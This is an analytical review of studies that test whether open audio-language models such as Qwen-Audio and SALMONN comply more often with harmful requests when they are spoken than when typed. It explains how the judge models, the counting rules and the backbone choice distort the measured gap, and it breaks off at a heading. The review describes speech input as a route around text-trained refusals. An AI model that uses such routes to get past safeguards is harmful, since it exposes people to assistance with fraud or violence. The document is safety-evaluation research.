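# Do Open Audio-Language Models Refuse Spoken Harmful Requests as Often as Typed Ones?

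## What is compared when the same harmful request is typed and spoken?

An audio-language model is a language model that takes speech or other sound as input, usually alongside text, and answers in text or speech. Companies and university groups have released many such models since 2023, including Qwen-Audio from Alibaba, SALMONN from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, and SpeechGPT from Fudan University. Developers usually build them by attaching a speech front end to an existing text model, called the language backbone. Many text models have been trained to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, but mostly on typed text. Researchers therefore convert standard sets of harmful requests into synthetic speech, give audio-language models both the spoken and typed versions, and compare how often the models comply with each.

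### From sound to the language backbone

*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides an audio-language model into an encoder, a projector and a backbone. The encoder turns sound into numerical features. The projector, which many papers call an adapter, converts those features into a form the backbone can process.

When a user types the sentence, a tokenizer splits it into pieces (here mostly whole words) and gives each piece its number in a fixed vocabulary. The backbone then looks up a vector for each number, which is a list of real numbers learned in training. In Qwen-7B, the backbone of Qwen-Audio, each vector has 4,096 entries. The sentence has six words and a full stop, so it becomes about seven vectors, which are the input to the rest of the model.

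Now suppose a user takes two seconds to say the sentence aloud. In *Qwen-Audio* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the software resamples the recording to 16,000 values per second, then measures the energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. The encoder, Whisper-large-v2, which OpenAI trained to transcribe and translate speech, turns these measurements into feature vectors. A pooling step then shortens the sequence so that each vector covers about 40 milliseconds, which gives fifty vectors for two seconds of speech. An adapter converts each vector to the backbone's input size; *A Survey on Speech Large Language Models for Understanding* (2024) lists a single linear layer for this job. The backbone therefore receives fifty vectors instead of the seven it would receive for the typed sentence, and none of them has to equal the stored vector for "cat" or any other word.

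*SALMONN* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compresses the audio more heavily. It runs two encoders side by side, Whisper for speech and BEATs for other sounds, and passes their output to a small attention network called a Q-Former, which reduces each third of a second to one vector. The spoken sentence then takes up about six positions.

Both models give the backbone continuous features, which are vectors of real numbers. The alternative is discrete speech tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. *Spirit LM* (Nguyen, Muller and colleagues, 2024) gets its tokens from HuBERT, an encoder trained to predict masked stretches of sound. A clustering step assigns each short stretch of speech to one of 501 clusters, and the cluster's number becomes the token. In the paper's example, which is also the cat sentence, "The cat" and "the mat" stay as text, while "sat on" becomes a run of speech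 tokens that begins with 3 and 7 and ends with 200. In training, the input switches between text and speech at random word boundaries, which the developers hoped would teach the model to line up the two. *GLM-4-Voice* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2024) also uses discrete tokens, at 12.5 per second, so the two-second sentence becomes 25 tokens. Its tokenizer was made by adding a layer to Whisper that replaces each vector with an entry from a learned codebook.

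According to *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), continuous features keep more of the speaker's accent, emotion and style than discrete tokens do, and developers can add them without changing the backbone's vocabulary. Discrete tokens lose fine acoustic detail and usually require new vocabulary entries. The paper distinguishes both designs from the cascade, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the speech and an ordinary text model reads the transcript. In a cascade, the text model therefore receives the same input whether a request is spoken or typed, apart from transcription errors.

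Developers also differ in how much of the backbone they change when they join the parts. For Qwen-Audio, Chu and colleagues first froze the backbone and trained the encoder on more than 30 audio tasks. To make the chat version, they then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the backbone on 20,000 instruction examples, some with audio and some with only text. Tang's group froze SALMONN's backbone and encoders and trained only the Q-Former and a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), together about 0.24% of the model. The GLM-4-Voice team, by contrast, continued pre-training the whole backbone on a trillion tokens of mixed speech and text.

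### Which backbone sits under which model

We can't tell whether an audio model kept or lost its backbone's refusals without knowing what the backbone was, and papers don't always report this consistently. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark for audio-language models, lists SpeechGPT in a table as a 7-billion-parameter model with a LLaMA-13B backbone, but its text calls the backbone Vicuna-7B. *SpeechGPT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the model, names LLaMA-13B. The GLM-4-Voice report also lists SpeechGPT at 7 billion parameters, so later researchers may have tested a smaller version than the one in the original paper. The discrepancy matters little for refusals, since neither LLaMA nor Vicuna had safety training.

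Qwen2-Audio has a similar problem, because sources disagree about its backbone. The 2024 survey of speech models lists it as Qwen2-7B. The developers' *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists the older Qwen-7B, as does *Hearing to Translate* (2025), a study of speech translation.

In the table below, the rows from Qwen-Audio to GLM-4-Voice follow the models' own reports. The rest follow Peng and colleagues and are a little less trustworthy because of the SpeechGPT mix-up, although another survey, *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025), confirms that LLaMA-Omni uses Whisper.

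| Model | Encoder | Input to backbone | Backbone | Kind of backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | Whisper-large-v2 | continuous | Qwen-7B | base |
| Qwen2-Audio | Whisper-large-v3 | continuous | Qwen-7B | base |
| SALMONN | Whisper-large-v2 and BEATs | continuous | Vicuna-13B | chat, no safety training |
| SpeechGPT | HuBERT | discrete | LLaMA-13B | base |
| Spirit LM | HuBERT | discrete | Llama-2-7B | base |
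| GLM-4-Voice | own tokenizer, from Whisper-large-v3 | discrete | GLM-4-9B-Base | base |
| LLaMA-Omni | Whisper-large-v3 | continuous | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | chat, safety-trained |
| DiVA | Whisper-large-v3 | continuous | Llama-3-8B | base or chat version not specified |
| Freeze-Omni | convolutional layers and transformer | continuous | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | chat |
| VITA-1.0 | convolutional layers and transformer | continuous | Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 | base |
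| VITA-1.5 | convolutional layers and transformer | continuous | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | chat |

A base model is trained to continue text, not to act as an assistant. Seven of these eleven models were built on a base model or on Vicuna, which *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes as not safety-aligned. The Spirit LM developers warn that their model, like all base models, can generate harmful content, and they recommend safety tuning for any product built on it. If a model of this kind reliably refuses harmful requests, the refusals must come largely from training after the developers attached the speech front end. LLaMA-Omni is a cleaner test of whether refusal carries over from text to speech, because Meta had already trained its backbone to refuse typed requests.

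### Why refusal might or might not carry over

Developers usually teach refusal in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning they show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, and the model learns to produce the refusal. In preference training they show it two answers to one request and mark the better one. The Qwen2-Audio report sets out one form of this, direct preference optimisation, which minimises the loss

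$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one. $P_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability assigned by a copy saved before this training, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls when the model shifts probability from the worse answer to the better one, relative to the saved copy. For a harmful request, the refusal would be $y_w$ and the compliant answer $y_l$. For Qwen2-Audio, $x$ included audio, so the model had preference training on sound as well as the text training of the models it was built on. Chu and colleagues say this preference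 training improved factuality and "adherence to desired behavior", but they do not say how many of the pairs, if any, dealt with harmful requests.

Text-only refusal training should arguably cover speech too, because much of the training that joins a model's audio and text parts is transcription, which rewards the model for treating a spoken word like its written form. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) found direct evidence of this in a Llama-3.2 model trained on mixed speech and text. The paper used the logit lens, a method that shows which word the model would output if it stopped at a given middle layer. For a recording of the word "teacher", the output changed from "tea" to "teach" to "teacher" at successively higher layers. If the upper layers work on something close to text, whatever they learned about refusing typed requests ought to apply to spoken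 ones. That is still an inference from single harmless words, and identifying a word is easier than recognising what a whole request is for.

It is just as reasonable to expect that refusal will not carry over to speech. The refusal examples were typed, so none of them contained the vectors that an adapter produces. The joining stage also has side effects, since the right response in a transcription or captioning exercise is always to do the task. Tang's group saw a version of this problem with SALMONN. After two stages of training on such exercises, the model sometimes ignored its instructions and responded as if asked for a transcript. It could barely manage tasks outside its training, although Vicuna, its underlying language model, handles open-ended instructions in text. The group repaired much of the damage with a third stage of only twelve training steps, each on a single story. They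 were not studying refusal, but this is a clear case of a model losing a text ability when the input was sound and regaining it with little training.

### The experiment and its three comparisons

The test material comes from work on text and image models. AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench are collections of harmful requests that researchers wrote or gathered to test text models. The FigStep questions come from a study of models that read images. Yang and colleagues dropped FigStep's questions about legal, medical and financial advice and kept 350 questions in seven categories. For JALMBench, Peng and colleagues pooled AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and a fourth set, MM-SafetyBench. They removed duplicates by hand, along with harmless requests such as one for ways to improve relations between police and communities, which left 246 requests.

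Both groups then converted the text to speech with Google's speech synthesiser, without changing the wording. A plain request is one in its original wording, with no trick added to get round refusal. The researchers gave the model each plain request as text and as speech, then used a judge model, a language model or classifier, to decide whether each answer was harmful. Yang's group asked every question five times and used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. Peng's group had GPT-4o score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or a 5 as harmful. The compliance rate is the share of requests that get a harmful answer. Papers call it the attack success rate, even for plain requests, and its exact value depends on the judge and the counting rule.

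Studies also differ in how they present the typed request. In JALMBench's set-up, several models, including LLaMA-Omni and SALMONN, required an audio input, so the researchers sent the typed request with one second of silence. Yang's group accompanied its spoken questions with a typed instruction asking for detailed steps, so it ran two typed versions, one with the bare question and one with the question inside a matching instruction. Only the version with the instruction can be fairly compared with the spoken question.

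After judging the answers, researchers can make three comparisons. These use the audio model's compliance rate on spoken requests ($S$), its rate on the same requests when typed ($T$), and the backbone's rate on the typed requests ($B$).

- **Spoken against typed, in one model** ($S - T$). The weights stay the same and only the input route changes. This is the spoken-typed gap, in percentage points, and a positive value means that speech is less safe.
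- **Audio model against backbone, both on typed text** ($T - B$). The input stays the same and the weights change. A positive value suggests that the joining training wore down refusals even for users who never speak to the model.
- **Spoken request against backbone** ($S - B$). This is the whole difference that a company would see if it replaced a text chatbot with a voice assistant built on it.

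The last is the sum of the other two:

$$S - B = (S - T) + (T - B)$$

In a hypothetical case, the backbone complies with 5% of typed harmful requests, while the audio model complies with 15% of typed requests and 40% of spoken ones. Of the total rise of 35 percentage points, 10 come from the change in the weights and 25 come from using speech instead of text. A study that reports only the total cannot separate these two effects. Reporting only the gap between spoken and typed requests can make a bad model look fine, since a model that complies with 60% of requests in either form has a gap of zero.

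Both comparisons with a backbone also depend on choosing the right backbone. For Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, Yang's group used Qwen-7B-Chat, a chat model that refuses most harmful questions. The developers of both audio models say they started from Qwen-7B. If that means the base model, as the name suggests, then the chat model and the audio models were developed separately from it, and a higher compliance rate in the audio models need not mean that they lost refusals they once had.

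## How is the gap measured, and what can distort it?

Choosing the wrong backbone can make these comparisons misleading. The way researchers count compliance can too, because they can get two quite different rates from the same answers.

### One attempt or five

Suppose a study puts each of $n$ requests to a model $k$ times. Let $h_{ij}$ be 1 if the answer to request $i$ on attempt $j$ is harmful, and 0 otherwise. The compliance rate per attempt is the share of all answers that are harmful:

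$$A = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} h_{ij}$$

The compliance rate per question is the share of requests that get a harmful answer at least once in $k$ attempts:

$$Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\, h_{ij}$$

Yang and colleagues report both rates, averaged over three full runs of five attempts at each question. They set the sampling temperature to 1.0, so the model picks each word at random in proportion to its probability and may refuse a question on one attempt but answer it on the next. Peng and colleagues had their models always pick the most probable word, so repeating a question would give the same answer. One attempt is therefore enough, and the two rates are equal.

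With several attempts, the rate per question can be much higher. Imagine a model that gives a harmful answer 28% of the time, whatever the request, with each attempt independent of the others. The chance of five harmless answers in a row is $0.72^5$, or about 19%, which gives

$$Q = 1 - 0.72^5 \approx 0.81$$

In real models, the rate rises less steeply with repeated attempts. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers in 28.11% of attempts at spoken questions, and it gave at least one harmful answer to 56.67% of the questions, compared with the 81% expected if attempts were independent. Attempts at the same question must therefore tend to have the same outcome, with the model almost always refusing some questions and almost always answering others.

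Repeated attempts also change the size of the gap between spoken and typed requests. Suppose each request is tried five times, the attempts are independent, and the model counts as complying if it complies at least once. Compliance rates of 5% typed and 10% spoken per attempt then become 23% and 41%, so the gap grows from 5 points to 18. Rates of 50% and 70% become 97% and nearly 100%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 3.

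The rate per question is reasonable to report, since it is closer to what a persistent user could get, but it can mislead when compared with rates from other studies. The headline figure from Yang and colleagues, an average of 69.14% for four open models on spoken questions, is a rate per question. The average per attempt is about 51%, which is the right figure to compare with the single-attempt rates in JALMBench.

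### What comes with the typed request

Ideally, the typed and spoken requests would differ only in how they reach the model. Researchers have used three kinds of typed control: the request alone, the request inside the instruction that accompanies the audio, and the request with a silent clip.

Yang and colleagues sent their spoken questions with a typed request for detailed steps. Their results for text-only models show that such an instruction can greatly increase harmful answers even without audio. Qwen-7B-Chat gave harmful answers in 2.17% of attempts with the typed questions alone and in 7.09% when the instruction surrounded them. For Vicuna-13B, the rate rose from 21.26% to 61.77%. For Qwen2-Audio, using the typed questions without the instruction as the control would raise the gap from 17 points to almost 22.

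Even the matched version is slightly flawed, because it introduces the typed question with "The audio content is" although there is no audio. A bigger limitation is that half of the spoken version is typed. Someone talking to a voice assistant does not also type a demand for detailed steps, so these rates probably overstate how often the models would comply with the spoken question alone.

Peng and colleagues added a silent clip for LLaMA-Omni, SALMONN, Freeze-Omni, both VITA models and the commercial GPT-4o-Audio. A silent clip is still an input, and it can change how a model behaves. Yang and colleagues tested this by pairing typed questions with 2 to 14 seconds of silence or random noise, which moved Qwen-Audio's rate per question by up to 32.58 points. Noise affected all four open models, while silence affected Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio but hardly changed the two SALMONN models.

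That is fairly reassuring about JALMBench's figures for SALMONN, and its Qwen2-Audio tests did not need a silent clip. Yang's group did not test LLaMA-Omni, Freeze-Omni or VITA, so the effect of silence on those models' typed rates is unknown. Freeze-Omni also accepts text only in its system prompt, which normally holds the developer's standing instructions, so Peng and colleagues put the harmful request there. A model might well treat a request differently when it seems to come from the developer.

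### Requests the model did not understand

A model that mishears a request will rarely give a harmful answer to it, so bad hearing can look like good safety. Let $u$ be the share of spoken requests that the model understands and $c$ its compliance rate on those. If misheard requests never get harmful answers, the measured rate is

$$S = u \times c$$

Suppose a model understands every typed request and complies with 30% of them, but understands only half of the spoken requests and complies with 50% of those. It then complies with 25% of all spoken requests, which gives a gap of −5 points. Speech looks safer, even though the model is much more likely to comply with a spoken request it understands than with a typed one.

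Some of the models in JALMBench seem to have this problem. Peng's group read 455 multiple-choice questions aloud, each with four options. VITA-1.5 got 71.2% right, but Spirit LM got only 9.7%, SpeechGPT 3.3% and SALMONN 2.6%. Guessing would give about 25%, so these three models must often have failed to name any option. A model that hears perfectly can still ignore the instruction to choose, so the score doesn't measure hearing alone. The questions were also long, averaging 18.9 seconds, whereas the harmful requests average about 12 words. Models may understand the requests better than these scores suggest. Still, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM complied less often with speech than with text, and the researchers blame weak audio performance, which seems likely to be at least part of the reason.

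A first check is the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model explicitly declines. If a model complies less often with spoken requests but does not refuse them more often, caution does not explain the lower compliance. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio's harmless answers mostly opened with refusals such as "I'm sorry". SALMONN-7B's harmless answers opened much like its harmful ones, and many were unrelated to the question.

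Aloufi and colleagues deal with comprehension more directly. They first use a judge model to check whether each answer shows that the audio model understood the request. They then drop the answers that fail this check and sort the rest into four levels.

| Level | Kind of answer | Rate it counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | explicit refusal | refusal |
| R1 | harmless answer that does not refuse | safe response |
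| R2 | unsafe content with warnings or disclaimers | compliance |
| R3 | unsafe content that carries out or advances the request | compliance |

If $D_c$ is the set of answers that pass the comprehension test and $\ell_i$ is the level of answer $i$, the comprehension-conditioned compliance rate is

$$\frac{|\{i \in D_c : \ell_i \in \{R2, R3\}\}|}{|D_c|}$$

The refusal and safe-response rates use the same denominator but count R0 and R1 answers instead of the two unsafe levels. Aloufi and colleagues also score the R2 and R3 answers for toxicity, meaning abusive language. Toxicity is separate from compliance, since a model can explain how to commit a crime without using abusive language.

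The weak point is how the judge decides whether a model understood the request. The judge is given only the request and the answer, and its instructions allow a refusal to count as understanding. A bare "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" fits almost any harmful request, including one that the model misheard. Suppose a model hears 80 of 100 requests correctly and complies with 24 of those, a true compliance rate of 30%. It gives irrelevant answers to 10 of the 20 requests it mishears and stock refusals to the other 10. The judge would probably accept those refusals, leaving 90 answers and a compliance rate of 27%, which is closer to the true rate than the raw 24% but still too low.

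The filter can also leave different requests in the two groups. If a model mishears requests that contain rare chemical names, the filter removes them from the spoken group but not from the typed one. It would be better to keep only requests that the model understood in both forms, and to test understanding separately, for example by asking the model to repeat what it heard.

Aloufi and colleagues compare spoken and typed requests using a score called cross-modal safety inconsistency. They define it as the relative degradation of safety performance from text to audio but give no formula. If the score measures the relative increase in compliance, a rise from 10% to 13% would count as 30%, although the gap is 3 percentage points. The score might instead be based on refusals, or on the share of requests that get a worse level when spoken. Without the formula, it can't be converted into a gap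 between spoken and typed requests.

### How far to trust the judge model

Studies of audio models have used at least four judges, and their reported agreement with people depends heavily on which answers the people checked. A common measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the judge and the human labels agree and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It is useful here because harmful answers can be rare. If only 5% are harmful, a judge that labels everything harmless agrees with people 95% of the time, but its kappa is zero.

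Yang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 and cite kappas of 0.747 and 0.801 from their earlier work on text. Later checks give similar or better figures. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues ran eight judges on 1,040 answers from two Llama chat models. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 reached a kappa of 0.79, missing 3 harmful answers and wrongly flagging 20 others. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), its kappa was 0.90 on 97 answers, and all five errors were harmless answers that it labelled as compliant. Llama Guard 3 therefore probably overstates compliance a little, as Yang's group acknowledges.

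GPT-4o, the judge in JALMBench, has the highest agreement with human labels, with a kappa of 0.97. Two graduate students checked 180 of its verdicts, and a third person settled disagreements. The sample is described as two answers from each of 9 input types and 12 models, but that would make 216. Most of the inputs were attacks, not plain requests. Other researchers found less agreement with different prompts and answers. Wan and colleagues tested four GPT-4o prompts and found kappas from 0.65 to 0.81. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) deliberately included many answers on which judges disagreed. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of its 132 clear-cut answers, and Llama Guard on 102. Much of the high agreement in other studies seems to come from answers that were easy to judge.

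The measured rate also depends on which scores count as harmful. On the scale that Peng's group used, the lowest such score is 4, which means the answer contains prohibited content without directly fulfilling the request. A 3 covers answers that engage with the request but are not glaringly inappropriate. With a different five-point prompt, Wan and colleagues got a compliance rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above, but 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5.

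Aloufi and colleagues' judge, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, agreed with one of the researchers on 85.33% of 150 items, but those included easier decisions, such as whether the model had understood the request. On the safety level itself, they agreed on 68% of 50 items. Some of the disagreements may be between R0 and R1, which would not affect the compliance rate. Even so, this judge has the weakest supporting evidence of the four.

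The HarmBench classifier is a model trained to detect whether an answer carries out a harmful request. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) used it on audio models' answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared it with the majority votes of three people on 596 answers. It caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. By contrast, Wan and colleagues found that it missed 21 of 48 harmful answers and wrongly flagged only 6. Many of the answers it missed were fake news or fake reviews. Gao used the classifier's own validation set, which may explain why it missed a smaller share of harmful answers in that test.

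| Judge model | Audio study | What counts as harmful | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Yang and colleagues | an "unsafe" label | kappa 0.75 to 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | Peng and colleagues | 4 or 5 out of 5 | kappa 0.97; 0.65 to 0.81 with other prompts |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Aloufi and colleagues | R2 or R3 | 68% on the four safety levels |
| HarmBench classifier | Foo and Lee | an answer that carries out the request | 90% in one test; kappa 0.65 in another |

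Judge errors do less damage to the gap than to the rates themselves, as long as the judge is equally good on both kinds of answer. Suppose it catches a share $r$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones. A true spoken rate of $S$ then appears as $rS + f(1-S)$, and the typed rate $T$ changes in the same way. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{measured gap} = (r - f)(S - T)$$

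Judge errors shrink the measured gap but don't reverse it, unless the judge does worse than chance. With the error rates Wan and colleagues found, a true gap of 20 points would appear as about 18 under Llama Guard 3 and 11 under the HarmBench classifier. With Gao's figures for the HarmBench classifier, it would appear as about 16.

It is risky to assume that a judge makes equal errors on answers to typed and spoken requests. Peng and colleagues noticed that SALMONN often replies with little more than "Sure", which one judge may treat as compliance and another as an empty answer. If speech produces more such replies than text, the choice of judge changes the gap and could even reverse it. The choice of judge did reverse the ranking when Wan and colleagues compared two text models. Human raters found 4.2% of Llama-2's answers harmful and 5.0% of Llama-3's. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4%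 for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. To rule this out for speech, researchers would have to check the judge separately on answers to typed and spoken requests. Peng's group took the plain requests in its human check only from the spoken set, and Aloufi's group does not report agreement separately for the two forms.

### A reference model from another branch

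A comparison with the wrong backbone mixes two effects. Let $B$ be the typed compliance rate of the checkpoint (the saved version of the text model) that the audio model started from, and $R$ that of the text model actually tested. The measured change is then

$$T - R = (T - B) + (B - R)$$

The term $B - R$ is just a difference between two text models and has nothing to do with audio.

The choice of text model for comparison could easily account for the larger part of the measured difference. With the matched instruction, Yang and colleagues measured compliance rates of 7.09% for Qwen-7B-Chat and 10.93% for Qwen2-Audio on typed questions, which looks like a small loss of safety. But if Qwen2-Audio started from the base model, and that model would have complied with 40% of the questions (an invented figure), later training would have cut compliance by 29 points. The measurements are consistent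 with either a small loss or a large gain in safety, and only a test of the original checkpoint can show which occurred. Models with a frozen backbone, such as Freeze-Omni, avoid much of this difficulty because their language weights are still those of the original text model.

### One request out of 246

Some published gaps are too small to be meaningful. In JALMBench, Qwen2-Audio complied with 17 of 246 typed requests (6.9%) and 18 of 246 spoken ones (7.3%), a difference of one request.

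Each rate also carries sampling error, because another set of 246 requests would give a somewhat different result. For 17 harmful answers out of 246, the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 10.8%, using Wilson's formula, which works well for small proportions. For rates near 50%, the margin is about 6 percentage points either way. Yang and colleagues collected 15 answers to each of their 350 questions, five in each of three runs. This gives a good estimate of how the model handles those questions, but it does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from using only 350 questions.

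Comparing two separate intervals is a poor way to test the gap, because the typed and spoken sets contain the same requests. Some requests are easy to refuse in any form, and others get a harmful answer in any form. Neither kind says anything about the effect of speech. The informative requests are those where the outcome changes. Let $b$ be the number that get a harmful answer only when spoken and $c$ the number that get one only when typed. The gap is $(b-c)/n$, and McNemar's test asks whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than chance would explain:

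$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Values above about 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. When $b + c$ is small, researchers should use the exact version, which treats each changed request as a coin toss.

In an invented example, a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 246 requests when they are typed and 32 when they are spoken, a gap of 4.9 points. A test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the gap could plausibly be chance. If 18 requests got a harmful answer in both forms, then 14 got one only when spoken ($b = 14$) and 2 only when typed ($c = 2$). This gives $\chi^2 = 9$ and an exact p-value of about 0.004, which is strong evidence of a real difference. If only 5 requests overlap, $b = 27$, $c = 15$ and $\chi^2 = 3.4$, which is not significant. The published percentages would be the same in both cases, so readers can't run the paired test without the results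 for each request.

A gap as large as LLaMA-Omni's in JALMBench, about 49 points, would be significant however the requests paired up. The test matters when a gap is only a few points or when a study covers many models. If ten models have no real gap and the tests are independent, there is up to a 40% chance that at least one model will show a significant gap at the 5% level.

Researchers already use paired tests on text models. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) applies McNemar's test to 300 pairs of prompts that differ only in how they describe the victim's relationship to the user. Wan and colleagues use the exact version of McNemar's test to compare attacks on the same requests, and they correct for multiple tests. When comparing speech with text, Peng and colleagues and Aloufi and colleagues report no paired test, and Yang and colleagues report none with their main results.

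Foo and Lee come closest among the audio studies. Instead of a yes-or-no verdict, they calculate how strongly a model leans towards refusal before it writes its first word:

$$G(x) = \log \frac{P_{\text{refuse}}(x)}{P_{\text{comply}}(x)}$$

Here $P_{\text{refuse}}(x)$ is the total probability that the model starts its answer to $x$ with a word from a fixed list of refusal openers such as "Sorry", and $P_{\text{comply}}(x)$ is the same for a list of compliant openers such as "Sure". A higher $G$ means a stronger lean towards refusal. $G$ is only a proxy, and its sign matched the verdict on the full answer for 81% of 180 answers from Qwen2.5-Omni. Foo and Lee measured how $G$ changed for each clip when they altered the model's internal activations, then resampled the clips to get confidence intervals. They did not compare speech with text this way, but the same method would work for spoken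 and typed versions of each request.

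## How do Qwen-Audio and SALMONN compare with their language backbones?

*Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, by Yang and colleagues at Monash University, was the first systematic study of spoken harmful requests. It was posted as a preprint in October 2024, and the final version appeared at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in spring 2025. An earlier project, SpeechGuard, had tested recordings that attackers deliberately alter. Yang's group started with the simpler case of a synthetic voice reading the question aloud.

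The 350 FigStep questions cover illegal activities, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud, pornography and invasions of privacy. Every figure in the table summarises 5,250 answers, from five attempts at each question in each of three runs.

Below, "bare" means the typed question alone, and "with instruction" means the question plus a typed request for detailed steps. The backbones accept only text, so they have no results for spoken questions.

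The table gives compliance rates in percent per question, with the rate per attempt in brackets.

| Audio model | Backbone, bare | Backbone, with instruction | Audio model, bare | Audio model, typed with instruction | Audio model, spoken with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 8.10 (2.17) | 21.81 (7.09) | 19.71 (7.47) | 44.00 (19.49) | 77.24 (56.65) |
| Qwen2-Audio | 8.10 (2.17) | 21.81 (7.09) | 20.95 (6.59) | 28.48 (10.93) | 56.67 (28.11) |
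| SALMONN-7B | 68.19 (39.96) | 80.86 (61.68) | 32.76 (24.00) | 63.90 (50.46) | 67.33 (52.06) |
| SALMONN-13B | 48.76 (21.26) | 76.38 (61.77) | 45.43 (38.86) | 70.29 (62.57) | 75.33 (68.76) |

Both Qwen models use Qwen-7B-Chat as their backbone. SALMONN-7B uses Vicuna-7B v1.5, and SALMONN-13B uses Vicuna-13B v1.1. The group also tested a closed model, Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro, which gave a harmful answer to only 1.81% of the spoken questions. Google runs a separate safety filter around Gemini, which may account for part of this low rate.

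### Where the headline figures come from

The headline rate of 69.14% is the mean of the four per-question rates in the last column:

$$\frac{77.24 + 56.67 + 67.33 + 75.33}{4} \approx 69.14$$

The headline number measures overall compliance with the spoken questions, not the effect of speech alone. When the same four models read the questions with the same instruction, they average 51.67%, so the mean gap is about 17 points. The text-only backbones average 50.22% with that instruction. Comparing the headline number with the bare typed questions, where the audio models average 29.71%, would give a gap of 39 points, but much of that would come from the instruction.

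The paper's introduction has a second number, an average "safety drop" of 45.15% for Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio compared with their backbone. This is the difference between the spoken rate and the backbone's rate with the instruction, averaged over the two models:

$$\frac{(77.24 - 21.81) + (56.67 - 21.81)}{2} = \frac{55.43 + 34.86}{2} \approx 45.15$$

The difference should be given in percentage points. The instructed backbone is a fair baseline, since the audio models got the instruction too. The same calculation would give about 59 points against the backbone without the instruction. It would give about 35 if measured per attempt, with both the audio models and the backbone instructed.

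Speech accounts for only part of the 45-point "safety drop". The gap between spoken and typed requests makes up 30.7 points on average, and the other 14.4, about a third of the drop, is the difference between the audio models and the backbone on typed text.

### From the backbone to the spoken question in three steps

Three changes separate a bare typed question to the backbone from a spoken question to the audio model: adding the instruction, swapping the backbone for the audio model, and replacing the typed question with speech. Made in that order, they change the per-question rate by the following amounts, in percentage points.

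| Audio model | Add instruction | Swap model | Use speech | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | +13.71 | +22.19 | +33.24 | +69.14 |
| Qwen2-Audio | +13.71 | +6.67 | +28.19 | +48.57 |
| SALMONN-7B | +12.67 | −16.96 | +3.43 | −0.86 |
| SALMONN-13B | +27.62 | −6.09 | +5.04 | +26.57 |

(The total for Qwen-Audio matches the headline average by coincidence.)

In the first step, which measures the instruction's effect on an ordinary text model, Qwen-7B-Chat goes from 8.10% to 21.81%. The second step keeps the text the same but swaps the model, which raises the figure to 44.00% for Qwen-Audio and 28.48% for Qwen2-Audio. The last step, the gap between spoken and typed requests, is the largest of the three for both Qwen audio models.

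Qwen-Audio also shows little sign of refusing once the question is spoken. Only about 3% of its harmless answers to spoken questions begin with "I'm", as in "I'm sorry". About three quarters begin with "The", as do about three quarters of its harmful answers. First words are a rough indicator, since some answers that start with "The question" may go on to decline, but they suggest that many of the remaining harmless answers are harmless for some reason other than refusal.

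The order of the two steps changes how many points each accounts for, but not their total. If we swap the model first, using bare typed questions, and then add the instruction, the swap accounts for 11.61 points instead of 22.19 for Qwen-Audio, and the instruction for 24.29 instead of 13.71. For Qwen2-Audio, the swap accounts for 12.85 points instead of 6.67, and the instruction for 7.53 instead of 13.71.

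This happens because the changes interact. The instruction worsens Qwen-Audio's result more than Qwen-7B-Chat's, so each change appears to have a larger effect when it is counted second. Neither order is the correct one. A claim that audio training made Qwen2-Audio 7 points worse therefore needs to state the test condition, because the same comparison gives 13 points with bare questions.

Speech comes last in both orders because the main experiment has no spoken questions without the instruction. The paper's appendix has such questions for one model, and including them changes the comparison considerably.

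### Most of Qwen2-Audio's gap needs the typed instruction

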